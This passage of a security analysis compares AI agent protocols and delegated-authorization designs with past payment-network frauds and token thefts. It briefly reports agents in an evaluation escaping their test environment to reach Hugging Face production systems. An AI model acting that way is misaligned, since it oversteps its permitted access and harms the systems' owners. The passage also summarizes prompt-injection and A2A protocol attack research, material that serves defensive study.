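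### Visa's protocol and the work at the FIDO Alliance

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol deals with an earlier step, when a merchant needs to distinguish shopping agents from the automated programs it would rather block from its website. According to Agentic Payment Research's *Protocol Deep Dive* (2026), a secondary account, Visa launched the protocol on October 14, 2025, and it uses signed web requests to show that an agent is authentic.

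Such a signature can tie a request to a recognized agent's key, but it does not by itself prove that a user approved a particular pair of shoes at a particular price. An AP2 mandate addresses the user's approval but not which visitors a merchant should let into the shop, so a merchant could sensibly use both.

The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops login standards, is now working on common rules. It announced two groups in April 2026. According to the alliance, members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair the first, which deals with how agents authenticate and receive delegated authority. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the second, which deals with payments.

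Google has contributed AP2 to FIDO's payments group, where standardization continues, although the AP2 project still publishes its code and specification. Mastercard has contributed Verifiable Intent, a framework it developed with Google. Google describes it as a tamper-proof log of the agent actions a user authorized. FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes both contributions as a foundation that the group will evaluate and develop further, so the eventual standard may differ from version 0.2, including in how it handles reuse.

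### What each check proves

| Check | Version and steward | What it proves if it succeeds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A Agent Card signature (optional) | 1.0.1, Agentic AI Foundation | The card is unchanged since the holder of a certain key signed it | Whether that key belongs to the company the client wants to deal with |
| A2A login | 1.0.1, Agentic AI Foundation | The client has valid credentials for the server | Whether the principal wanted this request, and which skill it invokes |
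| A2A authorization pause | 1.0.1, Agentic AI Foundation; section 7.6.4 is a working draft | The agent has asked for more authority | What the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it |
| MCP Client ID Metadata Document | July 28, 2026 revision, Agentic AI Foundation | Whoever controls a web address published the client's details | Whether that party is trustworthy, and what the client may do |
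| AP2 mandates, user present | 0.2, with standardization at the FIDO Alliance | The user, or a trusted agent provider, signed for this purchase at this price | Whether the provider's word is reliable, if the user did not sign directly |
| AP2 mandates, user absent | 0.2, with standardization at the FIDO Alliance | The agent's purchase is within limits that the user or a trusted provider signed | Whether the user would have wanted it, and who keeps track of earlier purchases |
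| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Launched October 2025, Visa | The request came from the holder of a recognized agent's key | Whether the user approved this purchase |

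## Which trust assumptions do agent protocols repeat?

The payment thefts exposed five assumptions that hold only while the right people control every participant's systems. A2A repeats two of them: that a valid credential means the request was approved, and that each participant will secure its own endpoint. It leaves each company to check the purpose of a request. It gives receivers better records than many banks had and a way to ask before acting, but doesn't require anyone to use either.

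| Assumption | How it failed in payments | Verdict for A2A |
|---|---|---|
| A valid credential means the organization approved the message | The New York Fed paid authenticated orders that Bangladesh Bank had never given | Repeated |
| Each participant secures its own endpoint, so others need not check | A break-in at C&M Software exposed several Brazilian institutions | Repeated |
| The receiver checks form, and someone else checks purpose | The Fed checked format and sanctions but not the customer's usual activity | Left to each deployment |
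| The sender's records will expose a false message | Punjab National Bank's accounts omitted false guarantees for almost seven years | Partly repeated |
| The receiver can reach the sender before the action is final | The Fed's questions went unread in Dhaka while money moved in Manila | Partly repeated |

### A valid credential means approval

Under the A2A specification, messages have no signature and no field for the principal, so the supplier has little evidence of approval beyond the login, which the specification does not treat as proof.

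In *A2ABreak*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn version 1.0 of the A2A specification into a formal model with 37 states, such as a task waiting for authorization, and 76 possible moves between them. Every party in the model obeys each "must" and "should" rule and switches on every optional protection, including card signing. The researchers searched the model for sequences that would still violate one of A2A's own security goals and found 15 distinct candidates. Expert reviewers confirmed 11 and rejected the other four because an existing rule prevented them.

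One confirmed weakness is that each agent in a delegation chain learns only the identity of its immediate caller, so a supplier dealing with the freight company's agent cannot verify through A2A that the pump maker is behind the request. Similarly, when an agent several steps away pauses to ask for more authority, the request appears to come from the agent nearest the manager, who cannot see which company asked. A hijacked agent in the middle could also keep a credential that passed through it and use it again.

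A2A also lets a client group related tasks into a conversation under a shared identifier, but Lotfi and colleagues found no rule that ties this identifier to the client that started the conversation. Another authenticated customer could therefore receive answers that draw on the pump maker's earlier orders, or influence how the supplier's agent handles later ones. This finding depends partly on how one reads section 13.1 of the A2A specification, which requires access limits for "tasks and other resources". A supplier that counts a conversation as a resource would already have to check who owns it. Lotfi and colleagues read the section as covering only tasks and want A2A to state the ownership rule explicitly.

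These findings concern the specification's text, not any company's software, and a supplier may have added its own checks. Lotfi and colleagues reported both weaknesses to A2A's maintainers and are working with the project's steering committee on changes.

AP2 avoids the assumption only when the user signs personally. If a merchant accepts an agent provider's assurance instead, it relies on the provider's key as the Fed relied on Bangladesh Bank's credentials.

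### Each participant secures its own endpoint

Section 13.4 of the A2A specification lists sensible precautions, such as replacing credentials periodically, logging failed logins, limiting the number of requests and watching for unusual patterns. Nearly all of these are "should" rules, and the supplier cannot check whether the pump maker follows them. A2A's principle of opaque execution makes checking even harder.

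SWIFT relied on its members in much the same way until it introduced attestations in 2017. Attestations are weak evidence of security, but A2A has nothing comparable. Even a signed Agent Card does not show whether the computers behind it are secure.

The signature doesn't show that the card's description of the agent is true either. Lotfi and colleagues point out that a company can advertise a skill its agent lacks, receive confidential data for the work and return invented results without breaking any rule of the protocol. A client that chooses agents by their cards is trusting each company to describe its own agent accurately.

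### Stolen tokens at Salesloft Drift and Klue

Evidence from outside payments suggests that both assumptions are already causing harm. Salesloft sells software for sales teams, including Drift, an AI chat agent that talks to potential customers. Companies that used Drift had given it access tokens for their accounts at Salesforce, where many businesses keep customer records.

From August 8 to at least August 18, 2025, an intruder used stolen Drift tokens to copy large amounts of data from these accounts. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), who reported the theft for Google's threat intelligence group in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, concluded that the intruder mainly wanted passwords and keys that customers had left in the data and that might open other systems. The intruder did not need a flaw in Salesforce's core platform, because the tokens were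 valid and belonged to an application that customers had approved.

Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted organizations". Some of these may not have lost data, so the number of confirmed thefts could be much lower. Salesloft initially indicated that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. But on August 28, Larsen and colleagues reported that the intruder had also used Drift's email tokens to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens stored in or connected to the platform as compromised.

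The closest payment case is C&M Software in Brazil, where thieves also reached many institutions through one provider. A Drift customer could have protected its own computers perfectly and still lost data, because Salesloft held the tokens.

Drift's use of AI does not seem to have mattered, because the intruder did not need to mislead a language model. Tokens stolen from an ordinary program would have worked just as well. The case is therefore good evidence about delegated access but not about how AI agents behave.

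A similar theft followed in 2026 at Klue, which sells an AI platform for tracking competitors. According to a *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, Klue detected a break-in on June 12. An intruder had used a compromised service account (a login meant for software) to steal the tokens that connected Klue to its customers' other systems, and then copied data from the customers' Salesforce accounts. More than a dozen organizations confirmed that the breach had affected them. Several, including BeyondTrust, Huntress and Recorded Future, sell security products, but their expertise evidently did not protect them.

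Klue claims roughly 500 customers, according to Martin on the news site Salesforce Ben, and the confirmed victims are a small part of that number. Martin also compares the case to Drift and to a 2025 compromise at the software company Gainsight. The damage to each victim may have been limited too. HackerOne's *Security Advisory* says the intruder copied business contacts and sales information but did not reach the company's products or infrastructure.

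A single employee's stolen token can also give an intruder access to a company's internal systems. In March 2026 an intruder used one to enter the Google Workspace account of an employee at Vercel, a web hosting company, and then reached Vercel's internal systems. Trend Micro says this use of the token was confirmed by both Vercel and Context.ai, the company that Vercel's chief executive named in connection with the breach. Claims that someone later offered Vercel's data for sale remain unverified.

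### The receiver checks form, and someone else checks purpose

On paper, A2A requires more of a receiving supplier than the Fed required of itself in 2016, because the supplier has to authorize every operation. But the supplier also writes the authorization rule and can make it as loose as it likes.

A stricter rule is harder to automate for agents than for payments. SWIFT messages put the payee, amount and intermediary bank in fixed fields, so software can check them directly. An A2A order may put the quantity, price and delivery address in one sentence, which the supplier's language model may misread. Each MCP request names its tool, but software can't tell from the name "place order" whether the order is wanted.

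Like the Fed, the supplier does have the customer's history. It can see that the pump maker usually buys 40 bearings a month and question an order for 4,000. The A2A specification says agents should monitor for unusual patterns, but its examples, "rapid task creation" and "excessive cancellations", concern the number of requests and not their content. A rule of that kind might have caught the burst of payment orders from Dhaka, but it would miss one very large order.

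In a delegation chain, every company can assume that another has checked the purpose. The freight company may think the pump maker's agent asked the manager about a new delivery address, while the supplier thinks the freight company did. A2A does not assign this check to anyone, so whoever deploys it has to. For purchases, the merchant can at least check AP2's signed limits.

### The sender's records will expose a false message

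The intruders at Bangladesh Bank hid their false orders from the bank's staff. A2A makes this harder because the supplier can keep its own record of each task. Version 1.0 added an operation that lets a client list all the tasks it is entitled to see. Ghumare values this because a client that loses its task identifiers no longer loses the work.

The same list could serve the same purpose as SWIFT's Daily Validation Reports. An intruder in the pump maker's systems can delete the local copy of an order but not the supplier's, so an employee who requests the list each morning would find orders that nobody meant to place. The employee should use a separate computer with its own login, because an intruder on the agent's computer could change the list before anyone read it.

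This record has gaps. The supplier's agent may answer a message directly without opening a task, which would leave the exchange off the list. The pump maker also has to ask every supplier separately, because no central operator sees all its messages. A supplier may not keep the tasks for long. According to Ghumare, the standard software kit stores them in memory by default, so they disappear when the program restarts. Ghumare considers this fine for a sample but not for anything a customer uses. Under the specification, agents should keep audit trails for sensitive operations, but they don't have to.

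Longer chains are harder to reconstruct. A request may pass from one company's agent to another's, then through a gateway to several MCP servers. Ghumare notes that each layer keeps its own logs. An investigator would have to obtain these logs from different companies and match them up.

The Drift case shows why records outside the intruder's control are useful. The intruder deleted the jobs that had extracted the data, but Salesforce's logs were unaffected, and customers could still search them for evidence of what had been taken. However, logs stop a theft only if someone reads them while it is happening. A2A makes such a check possible but doesn't require either side to do it, and to that extent it still relies on the sender to notice a theft.

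### The receiver can reach the sender in time

A2A's authorization pause improves on the Fed's position because a supplier's agent can ask before any goods ship. But A2A doesn't specify which orders the agent should ask about, so it will probably not stop a false order that looks routine.

An intruder who controls the pump maker's agent can also answer the question, and the supplier may have no other contact details for the company. An Agent Card can give the company's name and website, but the specification's sample card contains no emergency number, and a client that only sends orders doesn't need a card at all. An approval tool from AGNTCY avoids part of this problem by sending a registered device a notification that shows who is calling whom and with what tool. This is out-of-band confirmation unless the intruder also controls the device.

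A2A sets no time limit on a paused task. Lotfi and colleagues count this among the 11 weaknesses they identify because a task could wait forever. Waiting is safer if the order is suspicious, since the bearings don't ship. But a genuine order would also be stuck, and the pump maker might have to stop production.

An agent that receives a request for data has to ask any questions before releasing it, because nobody can usefully return copied data the way the bank in Sri Lanka could return $20 million. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on August 20, 2025, 12 days after the earliest known theft, which stopped further copying with those tokens but recovered none of the data already taken. A2A leaves it to the receiver to decide whether to ask before releasing data.

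### How other agent protocols compare

*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani et al., 2026) compares A2A and MCP with two less established protocols, Agora and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP). Agora lets agents use shared documents to negotiate how they will communicate. ANP gives each agent a cryptographic identifier that does not depend on a central registry. Three of the paper's seven authors work at Mastercard.

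The study covers 12 weaknesses in setup, operation and updates. It rates the likelihood and impact of each from 1 to 3 and multiplies the two ratings. A score of 6 or 9 counts as high risk, and 3 or 4 as medium. No protocol is rated low-risk throughout. In operation, MCP and Agora have a high overall risk and A2A a moderate one. ANP does best at setup because its identifiers are unique and hard to forge, but its results in operation are mixed. In all four protocols, old permissions can survive an update that should have ended them.

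These ratings are judgments about design, since the protocols were too new for Anbiaee and colleagues to use incident records. At least one point is out of date. They describe A2A's cards as unsigned, but version 1.0 allows signatures and sets out how to check them.

Their view that misuse of A2A credentials usually does only local damage is also questionable. They base it on each token's limited scope, but a thief can steal many tokens at once. Drift's tokens followed the same OAuth standard, and their theft threatened hundreds of organizations because one supplier held tokens from all of them.

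ANP's strength at setup would not have helped in the payment cases either. Bangladesh Bank's identity was never in doubt. A better identifier makes a participant harder to impersonate from outside, but an intruder inside the participant's systems can use the real identifier.

### Where the comparison with payments fails

The most important difference between payment networks and agent protocols is how they handle text. A bank's software reads the fields of a payment order without taking instructions from them, while an agent's language model may treat part of a message or web page as an instruction. Deng, Gui and Zhang (2026) survey research on this problem in *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web*. They warn that a request altered at one step of a delegation chain can lead several later services to act on the wrong goal. A malicious web page can also affect agents that never read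 it, through a summary written by one that did. The survey does not measure how often this happens in ordinary business use.

The controls that payment networks added to keep intruders out would do little against this kind of false order, because the pump maker's keys would be safe and its security staff would find no intruder. Comparing orders with the manager's requests would still work, as long as those requests are recorded where the agent can't change them.

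An agent can exceed its instructions even when no one misleads it. AGNTCY describes an OpenAI security evaluation in which agents with a legitimate goal, solving a benchmark, escaped their test environment. They then reached production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for anything that would help. The case involved no intruders or dishonest employees, both of which payment networks have had to deal with.

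Agent networks may also have nobody in charge. SWIFT can suspend a member, and Brazil's central bank disconnected Sinqia. The foundation behind A2A publishes a specification but does not carry the messages, and a company can use A2A without signing a membership contract.

In the Drift case, Salesforce partly filled this role. It helped revoke the tokens and removed Drift from its marketplace, which protected all its customers at once. Two companies whose agents talk directly have no such platform between them. If someone took over the pump maker's agent, each supplier would have to hear about it and revoke its own token. Lotfi and colleagues found that even then, a client might keep receiving data over a connection opened before the token was revoked.

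Agents have one clear advantage over banks in that they can ask for confirmation more easily. The Fed's telephone checks needed staff in New York and an official awake in Dhaka, and the Fed's staff could see only the action they were asked to take. An agent can stop at any step and wait for approval. AGNTCY adds that the person approving an agent's action can see both that action and the goal they originally set, and needs both to judge it.

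This advantage shrinks as the number of requests grows. A manager who receives 50 a day will probably approve some without reading them. The advantage also shrinks in long chains, where the manager may not be able to tell who made the request.

### Does authorization belong in a protocol?

A2A's designers could object that most of these criticisms concern something the protocol was never meant to do. Google's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* states that authorization depends on the agent's implementation, the data it handles and the company's policies. Palo Alto Networks' *Safeguarding AI Agents*, which credits a Google coordination team, likewise attributes the main risks to "implementation and usage practices". The IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), a working draft, proposes building agent authorization from existing standards.

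This objection is serious because a hospital and a bearing supplier need different rules about who may ask for what. SWIFT doesn't decide which payments a bank should make either, and The Clearing House made a related argument against the CPMI's draft strategy in 2017.

SWIFT's experience suggests that a common standard can supply evidence for a decision and leave the decision to each participant. Its security rules and attestations give banks some evidence about one another, while each bank still chooses its own payment limits and counterparties. SWIFT's fixed message fields already let banks screen automatically while deciding for themselves what to screen for.

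Lotfi and colleagues apply similar reasoning to delegation chains. They argue that the protocol must include proof of the original principal because every agent in the chain has to pass it on. If the freight company's software drops the proof, the supplier cannot restore it, even if its own controls are good.

The objection holds for some of the other weaknesses. Without any change to A2A, a careful supplier can tie conversations to the customers who started them, put a time limit on pauses and require a second approval for large orders. The protocol could still make these protections more common.

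SWIFT's example is a limited argument for changing a protocol. SWIFT imposed its security rules through contracts with its members, not through the message format, and it is still unclear how much the rules reduced fraud. Adding a field to A2A would not give anyone the power to demand better security from a careless company.

The A2A Project has begun to address one part of the problem with its *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension* (2026), a specification for authorization during a task, published in May 2026. The extension is experimental and may change in ways that break existing software. It is also optional, so a supplier will benefit only when the companies it deals with adopt it too.

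## What must a verifier check before accepting delegated authority?

A verifier has to check the sender's credentials and get evidence about the original grant, every later transfer of authority, and whether the authority is still available. Existing standards can tie a permission to one agent and make it expire. They are much weaker at showing that the original grantor was entitled to give the permission, and no signature can show how much of a budget is left. Several designs are meant to fill these gaps, but most are still drafts or research papers.

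### One order, three companies

Suppose the pump maker's manager lets the company's buying agent spend up to $5,000 on parts. The agent learns that a broker can get bearings quickly, so it delegates $2,000 of that spending authority to the broker's agent. The broker's agent orders 40 bearings for $1,850 from a supplier and asks the supplier to bill the pump maker. The supplier knows the broker well but has had little contact with the pump maker.

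| Step | Goods | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager to buying agent | Any parts | Up to $5,000 | Until December 18 |
| Buying agent to broker's agent | Bearings | Up to $2,000 | Until December 11 |
| Broker's agent to supplier | 40 bearings | $1,850 | December 8 |

If the broker were buying on its own account, the supplier would only need to know whether the broker could pay. Here the pump maker will owe the money, so the supplier has six questions:

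1. Who granted the authority?
2. Was that person entitled to grant it?
3. Did each step only narrow it?
4. Does it cover this order?
5. Is the broker's agent its rightful holder?
6. Is it current, unused and unrevoked?

### Who granted the authority?

OAuth's main tool for passing authority along is token exchange, in which a program gives a login service one token and gets back another for use elsewhere. The standard, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), distinguishes impersonation from delegation. With impersonation, the new token names only the manager, so the supplier cannot tell that an agent is involved. With delegation, the token also names the agent as the current "actor". It can list earlier actors too, so the supplier could see that the broker's agent is acting for the manager and that the buying agent did so before it.

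Token exchange can leave a record of the original chain, although *AIP* (Prakash, 2026), which proposes an alternative, claims that it doesn't. The record is weak evidence, however. The login service decides whether to include it. Under the standard, earlier actors are "informational only", and the supplier must ignore them when it decides whether to allow a request. The record also names the actors without giving the limits on their authority, so it doesn't show that the manager allowed $5,000 or that the buying agent passed on $2,000.

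Token exchange doesn't explain why one company should believe another's tokens. Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, address this in a specification that the IETF has approved. Applied to the bearings, it could work like this:

1. The buying agent asks the pump maker's login service for a grant, which is a short-lived signed statement addressed to the broker's login service.
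2. The broker's login service checks the signature with a key it already trusts and issues a token.
3. The buying agent uses this token to give the broker's agent the job.
4. The broker's agent exchanges the token at the broker's login service for a new grant, addressed to the supplier's login service.
5. The supplier's login service checks the broker's signature and issues a token for the order.

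The supplier therefore checks the broker's signature and never sees the pump maker's. Each login service may also add, remove or change details, because the manager may have a different username at each company and the pump maker may want to keep internal information private. *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (DeCock, 2026) describes a related draft in which a login service strips such information before a request leaves the company. But the supplier can't distinguish a broker that removed a username from one that invented the $2,000 limit.

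The broker can't solve this by forwarding the pump maker's original grant. The specification recommends addressing each grant to a single login service so that the recipient can't use it elsewhere, and the supplier's login service must reject a grant addressed to another service. This restriction is sensible, but it also keeps the original evidence from the supplier.

Authority is origin-verifiable if the final recipient can check the original grant without trusting the parties in between. Authority that reaches the supplier through the broker's login service isn't origin-verifiable, because the supplier has to trust the broker.

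One solution is for the pump maker's login service to issue a grant directly to the supplier's, though the two companies would have to set up this connection in advance. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), an IETF working group draft, relies on an identity provider that the receiving service already accepts for logins. That suits a company connecting the software it subscribes to, but a bearing supplier is less likely to accept logins from a customer's customer.

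The other solution is to send signed evidence along with the order. A verifiable credential, standardized by the World Wide Web Consortium, is a signed statement about a person, company or program. The pump maker could sign one that records the manager's grant, and the broker's agent could show it to the supplier, who would check it with the pump maker's public key. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) notes that the holder can choose to reveal only the claims a transaction needs, but that companies would have to build more of the machinery for renewing and revoking credentials than they do with existing login software. The manager's credential also covers only the first step, so the supplier still needs evidence that the buying agent passed $2,000 to the broker.

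### Was the manager entitled to grant it?

Before trusting the signer, the supplier needs a reason to believe that the key belongs to the pump maker, that whoever controls it may commit the pump maker to purchases, and that the pump maker keeps its permissions up to date. Checking the signature can't establish these facts. The check is a calculation that gives the same result to everyone who uses the same key, and a stranger could validly sign a statement that the pump maker will pay.

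In the Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) that Prakash proposes, a company publishes an identity document on its website that lists its public keys and is signed with one of them. According to Prakash, this signature reveals tampering even if someone takes over the website, but that holds only for a verifier that already knows the right key. An attacker could replace the document with one that lists and is signed with the attacker's own key, and any other verifier would find that signature valid.

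Schwenkschuster and colleagues make the same distinction. The receiving login service must trust both the other company's keys and "its authority to issue authorization grants". This trust may cover only some subjects. The pump maker's login service probably records who works there, but may not record who can approve a $5,000 purchase.

In the design by South and colleagues, the manager signs a delegation token that refers to an identity token for the manager and another for the agent. The supplier can then confirm that this manager delegated to this agent. But if the manager's identity token comes from a general provider such as Google, it cannot show that the pump maker limits its managers to $3,000.

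*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) deals with entitlement more directly. It was written by executives of ChainIT, an identity and payments company, and describes the company's own architecture. Each organization keeps a versioned record of who may act for it, in what role, for what purpose, within what limits, for how long, and when a second person must agree. A grant to an agent refers to a particular version of this record and includes a rule on whether the agent may pass its authority on. The supplier could therefore learn whether the manager may spend $5,000 and whether the buying agent was allowed to involve a broker.

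Blackburn and colleagues point out that the problem is older than AI agents. A finance director may still hold a genuine credential after the company has reduced the director's authority. Their record of authority helps only if the company updates it and the supplier trusts ChainIT to report it correctly. If an intruder takes over a manager's account, the record will still show that the manager was entitled to make a grant that the intruder actually made.

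### Did each step only narrow it?

Attenuation means that each step may reduce the authority but never increase it. Let S₀ be the set of purchases the manager allowed and S₁ the set that the buying agent allowed the broker's agent to make. In general, the rule is

Sᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Sᵢ

Every action allowed at one step must also have been allowed at the step before. Any bearing purchase of up to $2,000 by December 11 is also a parts purchase of up to $5,000 by December 18, so S₁ ⊆ S₀. If the rule holds at every step, everything allowed at the end of the chain was also allowed at the start.

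The rule applies to every kind of limit. If the buying agent let the broker spend $2,000 on bearings and office furniture, it would break the rule despite the lower amount, because the manager allowed only parts.

Budgets need a further rule. The buying agent could pass $2,000 to each of three brokers, and each permission would be narrower than the manager's, but together the brokers could spend $6,000. If the agent passes amounts b₁ to bₙ to different brokers and spends c itself, it must also keep

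b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ + c ≤ $5,000

The supplier deals with only one broker, so it can't check this sum.

Under token exchange, the login service is responsible for narrowing permissions. Schwenkschuster and colleagues require it to verify that a program isn't asking for more than its current token allows. The supplier sees only the permissions in the final token, so it has to trust that each login service made this check.

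Macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, let the holder of a token narrow it without contacting a login service. They use a function called HMAC, which computes a short code from a secret key and a text. Nobody can compute the right code without the key or work backwards from the code to the key. The issuer starts with a secret key k and the token's identifier:

s₀ = HMAC(k, identifier)

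To add the restriction "bearings only", the holder uses the current code as the key for the next one:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "bearings only")

The holder passes on the restriction and s₁ but not s₀. The next holder can add "at most $2,000" in the same way. It can't remove "bearings only", because that would require s₀. The verifier, who knows k, repeats the whole calculation and accepts the token only if the final codes match.

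Prakash notes that every verifier could also forge tokens, since it needs the secret key to check them. If the pump maker issued a macaroon and gave the supplier its key, the supplier could authorize itself to bill the pump maker. The scheme works better if the supplier issues the macaroon to the pump maker as an existing customer. The buying agent can then add restrictions and pass the macaroon to the broker, and the supplier can check it with its own key when it comes back. But this requires an existing relationship between the two companies, and the codes don't show who added each restriction or which manager approved the purchase.

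AIP uses public keys instead of a shared secret. It builds on Biscuit, an existing token format made of signed blocks. The manager, or a company system, signs the first block, which sets the permissions, the budget, an expiry time and the maximum number of delegations. The buying agent adds a block, signed with its own key, that names the broker's agent, narrows the permissions and gives the purpose. If the supplier trusts the first signer, it can use public keys to verify the original grant and every block added to it. A token fails if any block widens the permissions.

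*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) criticizes AIP for enforcing its limits by evaluating policy rules at each call, because a badly configured policy engine might allow too much. It proposes instead to sign an agent's maximum permissions into its credentials in stages, starting with the developer and the operator. This would help contain an agent that the broker had configured badly. But the signed permissions cover what the agent can do in general, so the supplier would still need evidence of how much the manager let it spend.

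All these methods need permissions that software can compare. If the manager wrote "get what the workshop needs", nobody could prove that an order for bearings is narrower than that instruction. South and colleagues suggest that the receiving agent restate such instructions as structured limits. The broker's agent might reply with "bearings, up to $2,000", which the buying agent or the manager would approve and log. South and colleagues warn that the restatement may be wrong and that the person reviewing it may not notice.

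### Does it cover this order?

OAuth scopes are usually short labels, such as "orders", "profile" and "history" in an example from the token exchange standard. The "orders" label might allow the broker's agent to place an order, but it can't limit the agent to $2,000 worth of bearings.

A newer OAuth standard, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a permission include structured details. A sample permission from AGNTCY specifies an action (a restart), the server where it may happen and the service concerned. A permission to buy the bearings might specify the item, the highest price and the delivery address. The supplier's software could then compare each detail with the order without using a language model to interpret the permission.

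The companies also have to agree on what the terms of the permission mean. Suppose freight adds $180 to a $1,850 order, bringing the bill to $2,030. The order is within the $2,000 limit if the limit covers only goods, but exceeds it if the limit includes delivery. Schwenkschuster and colleagues stress that both sides need the same interpretation but do not define a format for the permissions. When an order's authorization depends on such a question, the supplier should ask the pump maker before shipping.

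An order can be within the delegated limits and still be unwanted, as with AP2's mandates. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes a grant, which delegates authority for a task, from an approval, in which a person confirms a sensitive action. A supplier might accept the grant for ordinary orders and require an approval for unusual ones.

The verifier must check that the approval applies to the order the supplier will actually fill. Blackburn and colleagues do this with a hash of the payer, payee, amount, destination and other details, much as AP2 does with its checkout.

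DeCock describes an early draft that lets the supplier request the approval. The supplier refuses the order and returns a signed description of it. The broker's agent relays the description to a login service, which finds the right person to approve it and then issues a token for that order only. The agent retries the order with the token. Because the supplier signed the description, the agent can't show the manager a different order without invalidating the signature. The supplier must still name a login service that can find the right person at the pump maker.

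Permission to order bearings also does not cover everything that might help with the order. Zhou and Zhang note that access to a document need not include the authority to send it to anyone else. If the broker's agent attaches the pump maker's confidential drawings to the order, it needs separate permission to share them.

### Is the broker's agent the rightful holder?

The buying agent can guard against a stolen token by tying the $2,000 permission to a key held by the broker's agent. AGNTCY's sample permission does this with a fingerprint of the agent's public key.

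Many deployed systems don't work this way. Schwenkschuster and colleagues acknowledge that most access tokens in use are still bearer tokens, and that their own specification also uses bearer tokens for the grants that pass between companies. They suggest making these grants short-lived, accepting each one only once, and checking which program presents it.

The login service should make similar checks before it exchanges a token. The token exchange standard has an optional field for naming who may act for the manager, so the pump maker could list the broker's agent there. Jones and colleagues warn that if a login service doesn't authenticate the program making the request, anyone with a stolen token may be able to exchange it for a new one.

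The supplier can't tell from a key whether the broker's agent is using the authority for the right customer. The agent may be working for 50 companies at once and could charge one customer's bearings to another by mistake. AGNTCY's sample reduces this risk by including the identifier of the A2A task the permission was given for. The supplier can also check whether the delivery address matches the company being billed. These checks don't help if an intruder controls the broker's systems and can use the agent's key, as happened with clients' credentials at C&M Software.

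### Is it current, unused and unrevoked?

An expiry date is easy to check, but the manager may want to cancel the authority before that date. Token exchange doesn't link the new token to the old one, so cancelling the old token may leave the new one valid. A company can build its own system for passing on cancellations, but the standard doesn't require one.

In Schwenkschuster and colleagues' examples, each grant and each token lasts 60 seconds. The route through the broker uses two of each, so the supplier could still accept the order almost four minutes after the manager cancels the authority. This could happen if the manager cancels just after the pump maker's login service issues the first grant, the agents use every grant and token in its last second, and no login service checks for a cancellation. If each lasted an hour, the delay could be almost four hours.

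Schwenkschuster and colleagues also advise the receiving login service against issuing refresh tokens, which let a program obtain new access tokens without a new grant. With a refresh token, the broker's agent could keep ordering after the pump maker ended its access.

Companies can also notify each other of a cancellation using the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), a standard for sending notices when, for example, a login session ends or a credential changes. DeCock reports that OpenID Foundation members were due to vote in September and October 2026 on a more detailed profile meant to help different companies' software exchange these notices. The pump maker would still need to know which suppliers to notify, which is difficult if it doesn't know where the broker is ordering.

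A cancellation shouldn't stop the broker's work for other customers. Zhou and Zhang describe a design called VERA that treats delegations as a network of separate links. When the pump maker cancels its link, the broker's agent keeps any access it has through another valid link. They also warn that an agent may keep working after the agent that hired it has changed its plan, so the supplier should check the authority again before shipping a delayed order.

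To check whether the authority is unused, a verifier needs a record of spending, as with AP2's budgets. Suppose the buying agent orders $3,500 of parts elsewhere while the broker orders the $1,850 of bearings. Each order is within the manager's $5,000 limit, but together they total $5,350.

Blackburn and colleagues' system solves this by reserving the money before an order goes ahead, then issuing a credential that works once, for that exact transaction. If the $3,500 order comes first, only $1,500 is left and the system refuses the order for bearings. The pump maker could avoid this conflict by reserving the broker's $2,000 when the buying agent passes it on.

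A reservation system needs a shared record that every purchase goes through, so orders may have to wait if the record is unavailable. By contrast, a supplier can check AIP's signatures offline. For cancellations, Blackburn and colleagues allow a recent copy of the status for low-risk transactions, with a live check for riskier ones. Their spending limit can't rely on old copies, because two buyers might spend the same money.

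### Four designs compared

| | South and colleagues | AIP | Provable Authority | AGNTCY's task-bound profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the grant | The user signs a delegation token | A person or company system signs the first block | A grant refers to the organization's record of who may act | The permission names the person and its issuer |
| Narrowing | The receiving agent restates the limits for approval | Each agent signs a narrower block | The grant includes limits and a rule on passing them on | Listed as a goal, but the sample gives limits only for the final action |
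| This action | Limits in the delegation token | Policy rules in the token | A hash of the exact transaction | Structured details and a task identifier |
| Holder | A token identifying the agent | Keys named in the chain | A credential tied to a key | A key fingerprint |
| Current and unused | An expiry time or a place to check for revocation | An expiry time and a signed budget ceiling | Status checks, reserved money and single-use credentials | An expiry time, ending with the task |
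| Status | Research proposal | Research software in Python and Rust | Vendor architecture, with deployment varying | Sketch that AGNTCY does not yet issue |

AIP gives the supplier the best evidence that each agent narrowed the authority. Provable Authority is better for checking the manager's entitlement and the spending, but it depends on a service that all the companies trust. A supplier would benefit from combining a signed chain for the delegation with a live record for the budget.

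Prakash compares 11 approaches on seven properties and gives only AIP full marks. The properties include public-key checks, whether holders can narrow the authority they were given, and support for several protocols. They do not include whether the grantor was entitled to delegate that authority or whether the approach tracks what agents have spent. The ranking might look different on those two properties.

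AGNTCY's profile fits A2A most closely because it ties a permission to an A2A task. But its sample records earlier agents in the same field that OAuth token exchange uses, and the token exchange rules forbid the supplier from basing a decision on those agents. AGNTCY would have to add its own rules before the supplier could use the chain of agents to check that permissions narrowed with each delegation.

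The design by South and colleagues would be easier to add to existing login systems. It creates a privacy risk, because a provider that handles every login could track an agent's dealings with many companies. South and colleagues see verifiable credentials as a way to reduce this tracking and suggest combining the two approaches.

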